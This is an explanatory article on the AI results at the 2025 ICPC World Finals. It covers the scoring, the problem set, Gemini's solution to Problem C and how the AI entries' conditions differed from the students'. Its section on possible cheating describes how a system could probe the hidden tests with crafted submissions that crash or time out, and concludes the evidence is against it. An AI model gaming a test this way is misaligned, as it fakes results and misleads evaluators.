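# AI results at the 2025 ICPC World Finals: OpenAI and Google DeepMind

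## What is the ICPC World Finals, and how did the student teams do in Baku?

The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) is the main programming contest for university students. On 4 September 2025, AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind attempted the twelve problems of its World Finals. OpenAI's system solved all twelve. The best of the 139 student teams in Baku, Azerbaijan, solved eleven, and Google DeepMind's system solved ten. The companies disclosed their scores on 17 September, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Google reasoning models achieve gold-level scores in ICPC coding contest* (2025).

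Both AI systems ran separately from the student championship, under their own arrangements, and neither received a rank or a medal. Their results are usually described as "gold-medal level", which means that the same score would have put a student team in the top four, the only teams that win gold.

Both companies used reasoning models, which are language models trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Test-time compute is the computing power a system uses while solving a problem, rather than during training.

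### The format

The contest began as a local competition in North America in 1970 and held its first championship round in 1977. Nearly 3,000 universities from over 103 countries take part each year, according to *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* (Lin and Cheng, 2025), Google DeepMind's announcement of its result. Teams qualify for the finals through regional contests. Each university may send one team, and a student may compete in at most two finals.

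Under ICPC's rules for Baku, each team had three members, five hours and one computer. Contestants could not bring their own machines, calculators or stored code, but they could use some online reference material and three copies of a reference document they had prepared beforehand. With only one computer, two members could think while the third typed, but the team could code only one solution at a time. Benjamin Jeter, whose team solved nine problems, said in Arizona State University's *ASU's ICPC team closes World Finals with Highest Honors* that they had worked out a tenth but "there was no time to code it".

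Teams submit their programs to judging software, which runs them on test inputs the teams have never seen. For Baku, ICPC (2025) set a time limit for each test run of a problem and capped memory at 2 gigabytes. The judges accept a program only if it passes every test, and they give no partial credit. If a program fails, the team learns whether the cause was a compilation error, a run-time error, a wrong answer or too much time, and may fix the program and submit again. ICPC's *Judging Notes* (2024), from the year before Baku, warned that even misspelling the word "impossible" in the output gets "Wrong Answer", though the judges forgave a stray blank at the end of a line.

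The time limit makes this a contest about algorithms. Many problems have an obvious method, such as trying every possibility, that would eventually give the right answer but could take years on the larger test inputs. The team has to find a method that takes seconds.

### What a problem asks for

Problem C from Baku, *Bride of Pipe Stream*, is a fair example of an ICPC problem. A factory makes a liquid called Flubber, which flows through stations and ducts into a set of reservoirs. Each duct can be open, closed or partly open. The program reads a description of the network and must print the highest percentage *f* such that some setting of the ducts gives every reservoir at least *f* percent of the factory's output. The printed answer may be off by at most 0.000001.

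One of the sample cases in the problem statement is small enough to do by hand. It has one station, two reservoirs (call them P and Q) and three ducts:

- one duct delivers 50 percent of what enters it to P and nothing to Q;
- one delivers 50 percent to Q and nothing to P;
- one splits its flow, with 40 percent going to P and 60 percent to Q.

If all the Flubber goes down the splitting duct, P gets 40 percent and Q gets 60, so *f* is 40. Sending a fraction *x* of the flow down the duct that serves only P instead gives P 40 + 10*x* percent and Q 60 − 60*x*. When *x* is 2/7, both reservoirs get about 42.857 percent, which raises *f* and matches the sample answer. Teams have to write a program that finds this balance for any network the judges give it, including ones nobody could solve by hand.

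Contest problems differ from most ordinary software work. A contest problem is fully specified, a machine can check the answer, and nobody needs to read the program afterward. The University of New Brunswick, which runs a school contest with rules modeled on ICPC's, advises entrants not to spend time on proper style or comments unless these help them find the solution, since only correct output on unseen data counts. A professional programmer more often starts from a vague request and has to change a large body of other people's code, which someone else will then have to maintain. Skill at contest problems surely helps with some of that work, but the contest doesn't test that work directly.

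### How the scoring works

The contest ranks teams by the number of problems they solve and breaks ties in favor of the team with the lower penalty time. Each solved problem adds the minutes from the start of the contest to the accepted submission, plus 20 minutes for every earlier rejected submission on that problem. Compilation errors carry no penalty, and neither do failed submissions on a problem the team never solves. For example, the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's sixteen unsuccessful submissions on problem G added nothing to its penalty time.

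The winner's score is a good one to work through. On ICPC's *Final Scoreboard* (2025), St. Petersburg State University has eleven accepted problems, and their times in minutes add up as follows:

19 + 20 + 37 + 42 + 53 + 81 + 128 + 150 + 195 + 255 + 298 = 1,278

The judges rejected ten of the team's submissions: two each on E, G and K, and one each on A, B, H and J. At 20 minutes per rejection, that adds 200 minutes, bringing the team's penalty time to 1,478 minutes.

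This was the highest penalty time of any team in Baku. A champion can have a high total because every solved problem adds minutes, and time matters only between teams that solved the same number of problems. HSE University solved eight problems in just 653 minutes and came 18th.

St. Petersburg still nearly lost. It solved its eleventh problem, G, at minute 298 of 300. G added 338 penalty minutes (298 plus 40 for two rejected submissions), so without that last submission the team would have finished with ten problems and 1,140 penalty minutes. The University of Tokyo, with ten problems and 1,116 minutes, would have won. Spectators couldn't see this on the scoreboard, which the organizers had frozen for the final hour. The winning students were Leonid Danilevich, Maksim Turevskii and Fedor Ushakov. NEERC, the contest's regional organization for northern Eurasia, counted the title as their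 university's fifth.

### Where the gold line fell

| Rank | Team | Solved | Penalty time (minutes) | Medal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | St. Petersburg State University | 11 | 1,478 | Gold |
| 2 | University of Tokyo | 10 | 1,116 | Gold |
| 3 | Beijing Jiaotong University | 10 | 1,425 | Gold |
| 4 | Tsinghua University | 9 | 865 | Gold |
| 5 | Peking University | 9 | 887 | Silver |
| 17 | Arizona State University | 9 | 1,331 | None |

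CPHOF, an independent archive of programming contests, lists the same ranks, counts and times.

The top four teams won gold, the next four silver, and the next four bronze. Seventeen teams solved at least nine problems, and fourteen of them solved exactly nine, so the number of problems solved did not alone determine the medals. Of those fourteen teams, one won gold, four won silver, four won bronze, and five won no medal. Peking missed gold by 22 minutes. Its one rejected submission added a 20-minute penalty, but even without that it would have missed gold by two minutes.

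Some followers of the contest thought this reflected badly on the problem set. On the day of the results, chenjb (2025) posted *Comments on World Finals Baku's Problemset* on the competitive programming site Codeforces, complaining that the fourth-placed and seventeenth-placed teams had solved exactly the same problems. This is slightly inaccurate, since twelve of the fourteen teams that solved nine problems solved the same nine, while Seoul National University and Arizona State solved B instead of E. The complaint still seems right in substance, because for teams at that level the problem set measured speed and accuracy more than which problems they could solve.

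Only three teams solved ten or more problems, so an extra entrant with ten would have come fourth at worst, however slow it was. Both AI scores were therefore high enough for gold on the number of problems alone. With nine, a system would have had to beat Tsinghua's time of 865 minutes to win gold.

Baku is still the most recent World Finals. ICPC had scheduled the next one, in Dubai, for November 2026, but now lists it for 4 to 9 April 2027. Under the ICPC rules for Dubai, the top four teams will still win gold, but silver will extend to tenth place and bronze to twentieth.

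### Which problems the teams solved

The problems are lettered in alphabetical order by title, so the letters don't indicate difficulty. The counts from the scoreboard are a much better guide.

| Problem | Submissions | First solved (minute) | Teams that solved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 130 | 73 | 45 |
| B | 72 | 53 | 8 |
| C | 4 | – | 0 |
| D | 170 | 14 | 138 |
| E | 74 | 113 | 20 |
| F | 273 | 17 | 135 |
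| G | 31 | 270 | 2 |
| H | 278 | 71 | 66 |
| I | 211 | 23 | 135 |
| J | 287 | 35 | 128 |
| K | 154 | 69 | 72 |
| L | 193 | 6 | 138 |

Nearly every team solved problems D, F, I, J and L, which account for about three quarters of all accepted submissions. The most common score was five problems, achieved by 40 teams, and the median team solved six. The judges accepted 887 of the 1,877 submissions, or less than half.

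Problems B and G separated the top teams. St. Petersburg solved B at minute 53, and the next team to solve it was KAIST, a South Korean university, at minute 159. Only seven teams submitted anything for G. The National University of Singapore solved it on its first try at minute 270, and St. Petersburg solved it 28 minutes later.

No student team solved Problem C, the Flubber problem, and only four of the 139 teams submitted a solution to it. Beijing Jiaotong, Tsinghua, the University of Science in Ho Chi Minh City and the University of Belgrade each submitted once. Others may have thought about it without submitting, which the scoreboard doesn't record. All problems count the same, so a team does best to spend its five hours on those it expects to finish, and most teams still had easier ones open when time ran out. The lack of solutions is therefore good evidence that C looked hard to strong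 students, but weaker evidence about how many of them could have solved it with, say, another two hours and nothing else to do.

### Has any student team solved a full set?

No team solved every problem in Baku, but a team from ITMO University, also in St. Petersburg, had done so at the 2015 World Finals in Marrakech, Morocco. Gennady Korotkevich, Artem Vasilyev and Boris Minaev solved all 13 problems in the five hours. ITMO University reported at the time that no team had done this before. *Google and OpenAI Models Outperform Humans at ICPC Coding Finals* therefore appears to be wrong in calling a perfect score "a feat no human team has ever accomplished".

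Two other sources support the university's account of its own victory, which would be weaker evidence alone. The headline in *St. Petersburg National Research University ITMO Wins 2015 ACM-ICPC World Finals*, from Communications of the ACM, the magazine of the computing society whose name the contest then carried, called ITMO the first team to solve all 13 problems. The press release on the 2015 finals, reposted by the Russian software association RUSSOFT, gives the same count. Problem sets vary in difficulty from year to year, so the 2015 result doesn't show that the ITMO team would have solved all 12 problems in Baku.

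## What did the two systems solve, and how?

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have described their systems only in outline, so outsiders know more about what the systems submitted than about how they produced it.

### OpenAI's twelve

OpenAI used GPT-5, which was already publicly available, and an experimental reasoning model that it had not released. Both models generated candidate solutions, and the experimental model selected which ones to submit. This account comes from a post by Mostafa Rohaninejad, who worked on the project at OpenAI, quoted in Willison (2025).

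GPT-5 wrote the system's solutions to eleven problems, and each was correct on the first submission. The remaining problem, which Rohaninejad called the hardest, took nine submissions, and the experimental model wrote the one that passed. The system therefore made 20 submissions in total, of which the judge rejected eight. St. Petersburg State University solved eleven problems in 21 submissions. The eight rejections would have added 160 minutes of penalty time to a student team's total, but twelve solved problems rank above eleven regardless of time.

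In a Codeforces thread that jonathanirvings started about the two announcements, one commenter wondered whether an AI could work out the hidden tests by submitting an enormous number of programs and using the verdicts. Another replied that ICPC's judge doesn't reveal which test a program failed, and that the systems had made far too few submissions anyway. That seems right, since each rejection comes with one of four causes, so eight rejections carry at most 16 bits of information, a tiny amount compared with the hidden test data.

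It is less clear which model wrote the eight rejected programs. Ahmed El-Kishky, the OpenAI research lead who attended the finals, discussed them in a podcast interview a few weeks later. According to *How OpenAI Trained to Beat the World's Best Coders* (Crouse, 2025), the experimental model solved the last problem on its second attempt. This would be consistent with nine submissions if GPT-5 wrote seven of the rejected programs and the experimental model wrote one. OpenAI's statement that the experimental model was used "after GPT-5 encountered difficulties" supports that explanation but doesn't confirm it.

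The quotation comes from Romero (2025), in *A Tandem of GPT-5 And [Mystery Model] Has Beaten the Best Human Coders*. The company didn't disclose how many candidates GPT-5 wrote for each problem. Romero suggested that the experimental model might have provided most of the system's problem-solving ability by sorting through a large number of guesses from GPT-5.

Suppose a share *p* of GPT-5's candidates were right on each of the eleven problems. Picking one at random for each problem would then get all eleven right first time with probability *p*¹¹. If half the candidates were right, that's about 1 in 2,000. For an even chance, about 94 percent of them would have to be right. So either GPT-5 was right nearly every time, or something was filtering out its mistakes. The filtering needn't have taken much insight, because the models could run the programs they wrote, and running a program on the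 sample cases in the problem statement is enough to expose many wrong ones.

### Training and preparation

Rohaninejad wrote that "we did not train any model specifically for the ICPC" and that the system used no "bespoke test-time harness", or purpose-built software to steer the models during the contest. The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* reports that the same models had already reached gold-level scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad and the International Olympiad in Informatics, both contests for school students. That is decent evidence that OpenAI hadn't built them around one contest.

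Rohaninejad's statement doesn't rule out that the model practiced on old contest problems. OpenAI trains its reasoning models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and is trained to favor those that score well. Programming problems suit this method because a computer can score the answers. A model could practice on thousands of old contest problems this way without being trained specifically for the ICPC.

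El-Kishky credited much of the result to reinforcement learning. In the interview, he compared the trained models to people who try things, reach dead ends and correct course. He recalled that GPT-4 was so bad at contest problems that its attempts would crash the sandbox computer. Of the two models used in Baku, GPT-5 was faster and the experimental one was more powerful. OpenAI wanted to test both.

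He mostly described the logistics of the preparation. A small team traveled to Azerbaijan, and "people were nervous". A week before the contest, the team held a dry run, "spending long nights trying to make sure everything's working". Crouse reported that OpenAI didn't plan to release the experimental model but might use the research behind it in later ones. El-Kishky described contests as a way to measure progress rather than a goal in themselves.

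On Codeforces, one commenter doubted that OpenAI's experimental model existed, and another complained that the company had offered only statements and no confirmation. Others pointed to the solutions that both OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published. Anyone who knows the subject can judge from a published program whether its method works, but not which model wrote it or how many failed candidates came before it, so the doubters had a point about the process.

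### Google DeepMind's ten

Google DeepMind entered an advanced version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a reasoning model that paying users could get only in a lighter form. It solved eight problems in 45 minutes and two more within three hours, Lin and Cheng reported. No student team had solved more than four problems by minute 45, and only St. Petersburg and the National University of Singapore had solved that many, according to the scoreboard from ICPC (2025). Gemini had about two hours left for the last two problems but solved neither.

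Gemini's total time was 677 minutes, which would have put it second, between St. Petersburg and the University of Tokyo, which took 1,116 minutes to solve ten problems. Gemini started ten minutes after the students, and it isn't clear whether the 677 minutes count from its own start or theirs. The ranking is the same either way, because adding ten minutes for each of its ten solved problems would give 777, still well below Tokyo's total.

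A commenter in the Codeforces thread concluded from the companies' social media posts that Gemini made 17 submissions. The published times can't confirm that number, but they can show whether it is plausible. Ten programs were accepted, which would leave seven rejections. If all seven were on problems Gemini later solved, they account for 140 of the 677 minutes, at 20 minutes each, and the solving times add up to the other 537.

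Lin and Cheng's other figures are consistent with this. They put Problem C within the first half hour, so the solving times can add up to at most 705 minutes: 30 for C, 45 for each of the other seven early problems, and 180 for each of the last two. Without any rejections, Gemini would have had to finish almost every problem close to the latest time their description allows, so it probably did have some programs rejected. Seven is a reasonable number, but the only evidence for it is that one comment.

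Lin and Cheng noted that the best AI and human solutions together would have covered all twelve problems, so at least one student team must have solved each of the two that Gemini missed. Those two may be B and G, which were the hardest for the students after C, but this is only a guess, because what is hard for students isn't always hard for a model. El-Kishky made the same observation about OpenAI's system.

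### How Gemini worked

Several Gemini agents, copies of the model that could run code as well as write, worked on each problem. Each agent proposed its own solution and ran it against tests. The agents then revised their solutions based on all the attempts.

The last step differs from OpenAI's account, in which two models wrote candidates and one of the models chose among them. In Google DeepMind's system, a failed attempt could still help the other agents. Human contestants do something similar when they write a slow program that is certainly correct and compare its answers with those of a fast program on thousands of small random inputs. Programmers call this stress testing, and it catches mistakes that the sample cases miss. One commenter on Codeforces asked whether the AI systems had done it. Gemini's agents had the tools to do so, but Lin and Cheng didn't describe their tests in any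 detail.

Google DeepMind said more than OpenAI about its training. It used reinforcement learning on some of the hardest problems programmers have faced, with the model learning from feedback on its results. The announcement also credits a version of "Gemini Deep Think for ICPC" and thanks six experts in competitive programming for their insights. OpenAI said it had done no training for this particular contest, but Lin and Cheng made no such claim, and their wording suggests at least some tailoring.

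In Google DeepMind's internal studies, a similar version of Gemini also reached gold-medal level on the 2023 and 2024 World Finals problems, performing, by the company's account, as well as the world's top 20 competitive programmers. If so, the Baku score was not due to one lucky problem set. But these results are weaker evidence than the Baku score because the older problems had been public for a year or more, so they or their solutions may have been in the model's training data. The announcement also gives no scores for either year.

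### Problem C, step by step

Lin and Cheng explained Gemini's solution to only one problem, Problem C, which no student team solved. The aim in Problem C is to set the network so that the slowest-filling reservoir fills as fast as possible.

The official statement, which the solutions archive *ICPC 2025* reproduces, allows up to 10,000 stations, 20,000 ducts and three reservoirs, and sets a time limit of 12 seconds. Stations can divide their Flubber in any proportion, but each duct delivers fixed percentages to at most ten places. Flubber only flows downhill, so it never returns to a station it has left.

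A program can't try every setting because there are infinitely many. It also can't just keep improving the worst-off reservoir, because that usually takes Flubber from another reservoir, which may then become the worst-off.

Gemini got around this by giving each reservoir a priority weight, with the weights adding up to 1. The new task is to maximize the total Flubber delivered, counting each unit by the weight of the reservoir it reaches. This is far easier than the original task because a station no longer needs to divide its flow. It can do no better than send everything down the duct that adds the most to the weighted total.

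In an example much smaller than anything in the contest, one source feeds two ducts. The first delivers 80 percent of what enters it to reservoir P, and the second delivers 60 percent to reservoir Q. P has weight *w* and Q has weight 1 − *w*. A unit of Flubber contributes a weighted amount of 0.8*w* through P's duct or 0.6(1 − *w*) through Q's, so the most it can contribute is max(0.8*w*, 0.6(1 − *w*)).

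| Weight on P | Earnings from P's duct | Earnings from Q's duct | Best value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 3/7 | 0.343 | 0.343 | 0.343 |
| 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.64 |

The best value is lowest at *w* = 3/7, where both ducts give the same value, 12/35, or about 0.343. This is also the answer to the original question. If 3/7 of the flow goes to P's duct and 4/7 to Q's, P receives 0.8 × 3/7 = 12/35 of the flow and Q receives 0.6 × 4/7 = 12/35. Any other division leaves one of them with less.

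The lowest value is the answer partly because each choice of weights gives a ceiling on the answer. The earnings are a weighted average of the amounts in the reservoirs, and an average can't be below the smallest amount. So for any choice of weights, the best earnings are at least as high as the best achievable minimum.

By the minimax theorem, the lowest of these ceilings equals the answer. The theorem requires the possible outcomes to form a convex set, meaning that if the network can produce two outcomes, it can also produce any mixture of them. This holds here because stations can divide their flow in any proportion.

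The sample case with three ducts from the previous section works the same way. With weight *w* on P, the splitting duct gives 0.4*w* + 0.6(1 − *w*) and the duct that serves only P gives 0.5*w*. At *w* = 6/7, both give 3/7, or 42.857 percent, as in the sample answer. The best setting sends only 2/7 of the Flubber down the duct that serves only P, so the weight is not the share of the flow.

### From the small case to 10,000 stations

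In a large network, a station's best duct depends on what Flubber is worth at the stations below it. Gemini handled this with dynamic programming, which solves the smallest parts of a problem first and reuses their answers. The program starts at the lowest station and works up. At each station, it uses the values already found for the stations below to calculate what a unit of Flubber would earn in each duct, then keeps the highest value. The value at the top station is the best for the whole network.

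The other sample case in the problem statement has two stations and three reservoirs, P, Q and R. One duct from the top station delivers 80 percent to P and 10 percent to Q. The other duct delivers 30 percent to Q and 40 percent to the lower station, which passes everything on to R.

With equal weights of 1/3, a unit at the lower station is worth 1/3. At the top, a unit sent through the first duct is worth (0.8 + 0.1)/3 = 0.3, and a unit sent through the second is worth (0.3 + 0.4)/3, or about 0.233. The best value is 0.3, so no setting can give every reservoir more than 30 percent.

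Weights of 0.2 on P, 0.8 on Q and zero on R lower the ceiling to 24 percent, which is the sample answer. In the best setting, 30 percent of the flow goes down the first duct, which gives P and Q 24 percent each and R 28 percent. R's weight is zero because R gets more than it needs and so doesn't limit the answer.

The program still has to find the best weights without trying them all. The best value forms a bowl when plotted against the weights (mathematicians call such a function convex), so a search can't get stuck in a false low point. With two reservoirs there is only one weight to find, because the two weights add up to 1. Ternary search finds it by testing two points that divide the range into thirds. The outer third next to the higher point can't contain the only minimum, so the program discards it and repeats the process. About 46 rounds narrow the range to less than a hundred-millionth,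 which is precise enough for the permitted error.

With three reservoirs there are two weights to find, so Gemini nested one search inside another. The outer search tests values of one weight, and for each value the inner search finds the best value of the other. Each search makes 92 tests, two per round, so the method needs 92 × 92, or about 8,500, passes through the network. Each pass covers up to 200,000 duct outputs, for a total of at most about 1.7 billion small calculations. A program in a fast language should finish these in 12 seconds.

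A fourth reservoir would multiply the work by another 92 and make the search infeasible. The limit of three therefore looks like a hint from the problem setters that they had this kind of search in mind. The solution on *ICPC 2025* takes the same approach and includes a proof, but it uses golden-section search, a relative of ternary search that needs only one new test per round.

None of these tools is new, and strong contestants would know dynamic programming and ternary search well. The hard part is seeing that weights turn the problem into one these tools can solve. Gemini deserves credit for finding that step within half an hour, though it was applying known mathematics.

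OpenAI's system also solved C. It needed nine submissions for one problem, which Rohaninejad called the hardest without naming it in the post that Willison quoted. The little evidence available suggests that this problem wasn't C. In the thread that jonathanirvings started, a commenter found it suspicious that OpenAI's system had solved C before L, which was among the easiest problems for the students. If that order is right, C probably wasn't the problem that took nine submissions, since eight rejections would likely have delayed it until after L. Another commenter suggested that OpenAI had run a separate copy of the system on each problem, which would explain both the order and why the submission times were so close together.

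## Did the AI systems compete under the same conditions as the students?

The conditions were only partly the same. The students and both AI systems had five hours to solve the same twelve problems, and ICPC's judges accepted solutions from all three. But each student team had one computer, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind used an undisclosed amount of computing power and could work on many problems at once.

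OpenAI says its system competed under the same conditions as the students, The Decoder reported. But a commenter in jonathanirvings's Codeforces thread quoted ICPC's page on the entry as saying that OpenAI's team was "not limited by the more restrictive Championship environment". That quotation is second-hand, but it fits the rest of the evidence better than OpenAI's claim does.

| Condition | Students | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
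|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Contest area in Baku | On site in Baku, in the AI track | Remote |
| Start | Start of the contest | Exact time undisclosed | Ten minutes after the students |
| Problem format | Statements in English | The same PDFs | Undisclosed |
| Time limit | Five hours | Five hours | Five hours |
| Judge | ICPC's judges | ICPC's Local Judge | ICPC confirmed the solutions; live set-up undisclosed |
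| Hardware | One computer per team | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Tools | The software on the team's computer | Code-execution sandbox | Terminals for running code and tests |
| Internet | Approved reference material only | None | Undisclosed |
| Rejected submissions | 20 minutes each on solved problems | No penalty time in OpenAI's statement | Unclear whether the published time includes penalties |
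| Human involvement | Three students, no outside help | System chose what to submit; the rest undisclosed | Undisclosed |

### Two separate arrangements

OpenAI competed in what it called the "onsite AI track", which was separate from the student championship. It submitted its programs to the Local Judge, the ICPC judging system at the venue, which handled them "identically and concurrently" with the students' submissions. Both quotations come from an OpenAI statement in VentureBeat's *Google and OpenAI's coding wins at university competition show enterprise AI*.

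ICPC's published rules for Baku and Dubai don't mention an AI track, so outsiders can't look up what the track allowed. The commenter on Codeforces also quoted the phrase "special AI test environment added to the Local Judge". If the quotation is accurate, OpenAI had separate access to the same judging system.

According to Ticong (2025), in *OpenAI and Google DeepMind Outshine Students at World's Top Coding Contest*, OpenAI's models had the same test cases, memory limits and hardware as the student teams. The hardware claim can only be true of the machines that ran the submitted programs, because a model like GPT-5 needs far more computing power than a contest workstation has and presumably ran in a data center elsewhere. "On site" would then describe OpenAI's staff and the judging, not the computers running the models. At least one staff member, Mostafa Rohaninejad, spoke to the Azerbaijani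 news agency Trend at the venue on the day of the contest, but the conversation in Javadov (2025), *OpenAI focuses on building bridges with Azerbaijani students*, is about recruiting students.

Lin and Cheng wrote that Google DeepMind's system competed live and remotely, "following ICPC rules" and under the organizers' guidance. They didn't say which rules, but the system can't have followed all of them, since the rules require three enrolled students sharing one computer. They probably meant the rules on time, submissions and scoring.

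Gemini's late start probably didn't help it. Ten minutes into the contest, the students had solved only problem L, so someone watching the scoreboard would have learned just that L was easy.

One commenter suspected OpenAI of arranging better conditions than Google DeepMind's. The quoted ICPC wording doesn't show that, because it compares OpenAI only with the students. Still, the two companies competed under different arrangements and neither disclosed its computing power, so OpenAI's twelve solved problems and Google DeepMind's ten are not a controlled comparison of their models.

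### Tools and reference material

When the companies announced their results, it wasn't clear whether their models could run the code they wrote. Willison raised the question because both companies had reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad that July without tools. Ten days later he added an answer from Ahmed El-Kishky of OpenAI, who said its models could compile and test their programs in a code-execution sandbox but had no internet access.

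The sandbox seems fair, as do the terminals that Gemini's agents used, because students can also compile and test programs on their team's computer. Lin and Cheng didn't say whether Gemini's agents could reach the internet. If the agents followed the students' rules, they could consult nothing beyond the approved reference material.

The models' prior knowledge is a bigger difference. Students have to retype anything they use from their reference document, while a language model was trained on a vast amount of published code and can often write out a standard algorithm without looking anything up. Students also spend years memorizing algorithms, so this is a difference of degree, though a large one. It probably matters less on a problem like C, where knowing the standard methods isn't enough.

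There may have been smaller differences too. For example, students can ask the judges to clarify an ambiguous problem statement, and neither company said whether its system could.

### What did ICPC confirm?

According to a note at the end of Google DeepMind's announcement, ICPC confirmed that the submitted solutions were "complete and accepted", but its review did not include "validating our system, processes, or underlying model".

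So ICPC vouched for the programs but not for how Google DeepMind produced them. Its confirmation doesn't establish how much computing power Gemini used, how many programs it discarded or whether anyone helped it. In the same announcement, Bill Poucher, ICPC's executive director, calls the result "a key moment". He knows the contest well, but his praise doesn't show that ICPC checked anything more.

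ICPC doesn't seem to have published a similar note about OpenAI. Another commenter on Codeforces quoted ICPC's page as saying that OpenAI's models had solved the problems "under ICPC oversight", and wondered what that involved. With OpenAI's team on site, the organizers could have watched the staff and recorded each submission. Checking which models wrote the programs would have required access to OpenAI's computers, and neither OpenAI's statement nor the quoted wording mentions such access, so the limit that Google DeepMind described probably applied to OpenAI too.

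OpenAI's result in Baku was better verified than its result at the mathematical olympiad two months earlier. Ticong noted that three former medalists, rather than the organizers, had reviewed its olympiad answers. In Baku, the contest's own judging system checked its programs.

### Could the systems have cheated?

An AI model may do well on a test because it has already seen the questions. GPT-5, which solved eleven of the contest problems, was publicly available before the contest, so it can't have learned them from copies posted online afterwards. Someone would have had to leak them. The contest rules require the judges to solve every problem in advance, so solutions existed before 4 September. But there is no evidence of a leak, and one would have undermined the student contest too.

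A system with internet access might have copied solutions from people working on the problems that day. OpenAI says its models had no internet access, and for Gemini the timing is evidence against copying. Gemini had solved eight problems after 45 minutes, no later than minute 55 of the students' contest. By then, according to the ICPC scoreboard, the 139 teams together had solved only six different problems (B, D, F, I, J and L). So at least two of Gemini's first eight problems, including C, had no student solution to copy.

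People on Codeforces also suspected that a system could use its submissions to probe the hidden tests. For example, it might submit a program that crashes if the first number in a test is even and runs too long if it is odd. The verdict would then reveal which it was, and after enough submissions the system could write a program that just printed the expected answers.

The best evidence against the idea that OpenAI's system reconstructed the tests from verdicts is that it solved eleven problems on the first submission, when it had no earlier verdicts to learn from. It could have tried this only on the twelfth, where its eight rejections came without details and revealed far too little to reconstruct a set of tests. That many rejections was not unusual, since the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign had sixteen on Problem G alone. Gemini's rejections, seven by the one available count, would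 have revealed no more.

Human help is harder to rule out. Rohaninejad said the models wrote the solutions and chose which to submit. That leaves little for a person to do beyond starting the system and perhaps passing files along, but OpenAI hasn't described what people did. Lin and Cheng didn't say outright that nobody helped Gemini's agents, or whether the six programming experts they thanked had a role during the contest.

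Readers of the announcements also disagreed about how much people had helped each system. One commenter thought Google DeepMind's staff had used Gemini as a tool while OpenAI's system ran by itself, and another thought the opposite.

The results make it unlikely that occasional hints from a person explain them. Gemini solved eight problems in the time the fastest student teams took to solve four. OpenAI's system had no rejections on eleven problems, while St. Petersburg had ten rejections. A large group of experts working in parallel might have done something similar, but then both companies' accounts of what their models did would be false. That is possible, but there is no public evidence of it.

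### How much did the extra computing power matter?

A student team has five hours at the keyboard for twelve problems, an average of 25 minutes per problem. A system that runs just one copy of a model on each problem in parallel has five hours for each, or sixty in total. OpenAI's total was probably higher, since Crouse reports El-Kishky as saying that both of its models tried a problem several times. Google DeepMind put several agents on each problem.

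Neither company has said how many copies it ran, on what hardware or at what cost. OpenAI said it used no "bespoke test-time harness", but the models could still have run many times without one. OpenAI did use a small harness to scale up computing during a later contest on AtCoder, a Japanese programming site, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest*.

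Working in parallel especially distorts the penalty times. Suppose a team and an AI system each need 20 minutes for every problem, and each solves ten. The team works on one problem at a time, finishing them at minutes 20, 40, 60 and so on up to 200. Its penalty time is the sum of these, 1,100 minutes. The system works on all ten at once and finishes them all at minute 20, for a penalty time of 200 minutes. The scoring makes the system look more than five times faster, even though both take the same time on each problem.

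Real teams fall in between, because three people can think about different problems even if only one can type at a time. Still, the 1,100 minutes in this example are close to the 1,116 that the University of Tokyo needed for its ten problems. Gemini's 677 minutes would have put it ahead of Tokyo under ICPC's formula, but they don't show that it solved a typical problem faster than Tokyo's students did.

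Gemini would probably still have placed second even if the 677 minutes left out all penalties for rejected submissions. Even after a correction for the late start, Gemini would have needed 17 rejections to fall behind Tokyo.

The number of problems solved is a fairer measure than time, but extra computing power affects it too. Arizona State ran out of time to code its tenth problem and might well have scored higher with a second computer, as might other teams. OpenAI's system solved twelve problems and St. Petersburg solved eleven, but this does not show that the system beat St. Petersburg in an equal contest.

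The unequal conditions matter much less to the claim that the systems could solve these problems at all. A program that passes the hidden tests is just as correct however many computers were used to find it, and the systems had the same five hours as the students. Computing power was also not enough by itself, since Gemini missed two problems even though it had time left and Google DeepMind could run as many agents as it wanted.

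## Did the results mean as much as the companies said?

Both companies claimed that their results meant more than a high contest score. Lin and Cheng presented Gemini's result as a significant step toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. TechSpot reported that Quoc Le, a vice president at Google DeepMind, told the Financial Times that it was "a historic moment towards AGI". Later contests and research have tested some of these claims, and several have held up better than the evidence in September 2025 gave reason to expect.

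### Was it another Deep Blue?

Le also compared the result to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and to AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. In the same Guardian article of September 2025, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, said that Deep Blue had had almost no effect on applied AI and warned against reading much into the Baku result.

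GPT-5, which wrote eleven of OpenAI's twelve solutions, was a general model that people already used for many kinds of work, so any skill it had at algorithms was also available outside the contest. Russell was right about Deep Blue, but it could only play chess, so his point doesn't apply well to the ICPC results.

Le's comparison has a different weakness. Kasparov and Lee were among the best players in the world, while the teams in Baku were university students. Kasparov and Lee also played under rules that both sides had agreed on, whereas the AI systems at the ICPC ran under separate conditions from the teams, with an undisclosed amount of computing power.

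People close to the contest were impressed, though they mostly claimed less than Le did. ICPC's Bill Poucher described Gemini's result as important for "defining the AI tools and academic standards needed for the next generation", a statement more about education than AGI. Jelani Nelson, who has coached ICPC teams at Berkeley, Harvard and MIT, told reporters that a few years earlier he wouldn't have believed such a performance possible. He was especially impressed that the systems had no human in the loop, though he had to rely on the companies' accounts for that.

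Romero called OpenAI's score a breakthrough but rejected the idea that it amounted to AGI. He objected to the word "general" because GPT-5 could beat every student team in Baku and still fail at ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that children can solve. In his view, a system's best performance is weak evidence of generality if its worst performance stays low. That seems right, and no programming contest could have answered his objection, because such contests test only programming.

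### Does the ICPC suit AI unusually well?

A commenter in jonathanirvings's Codeforces thread thought the Baku finals were the first major programming contest in which an AI had outperformed every human contestant. The commenter suspected that ICPC problems are "AI-friendly", because OpenAI's systems had recently lost to people in two other contests.

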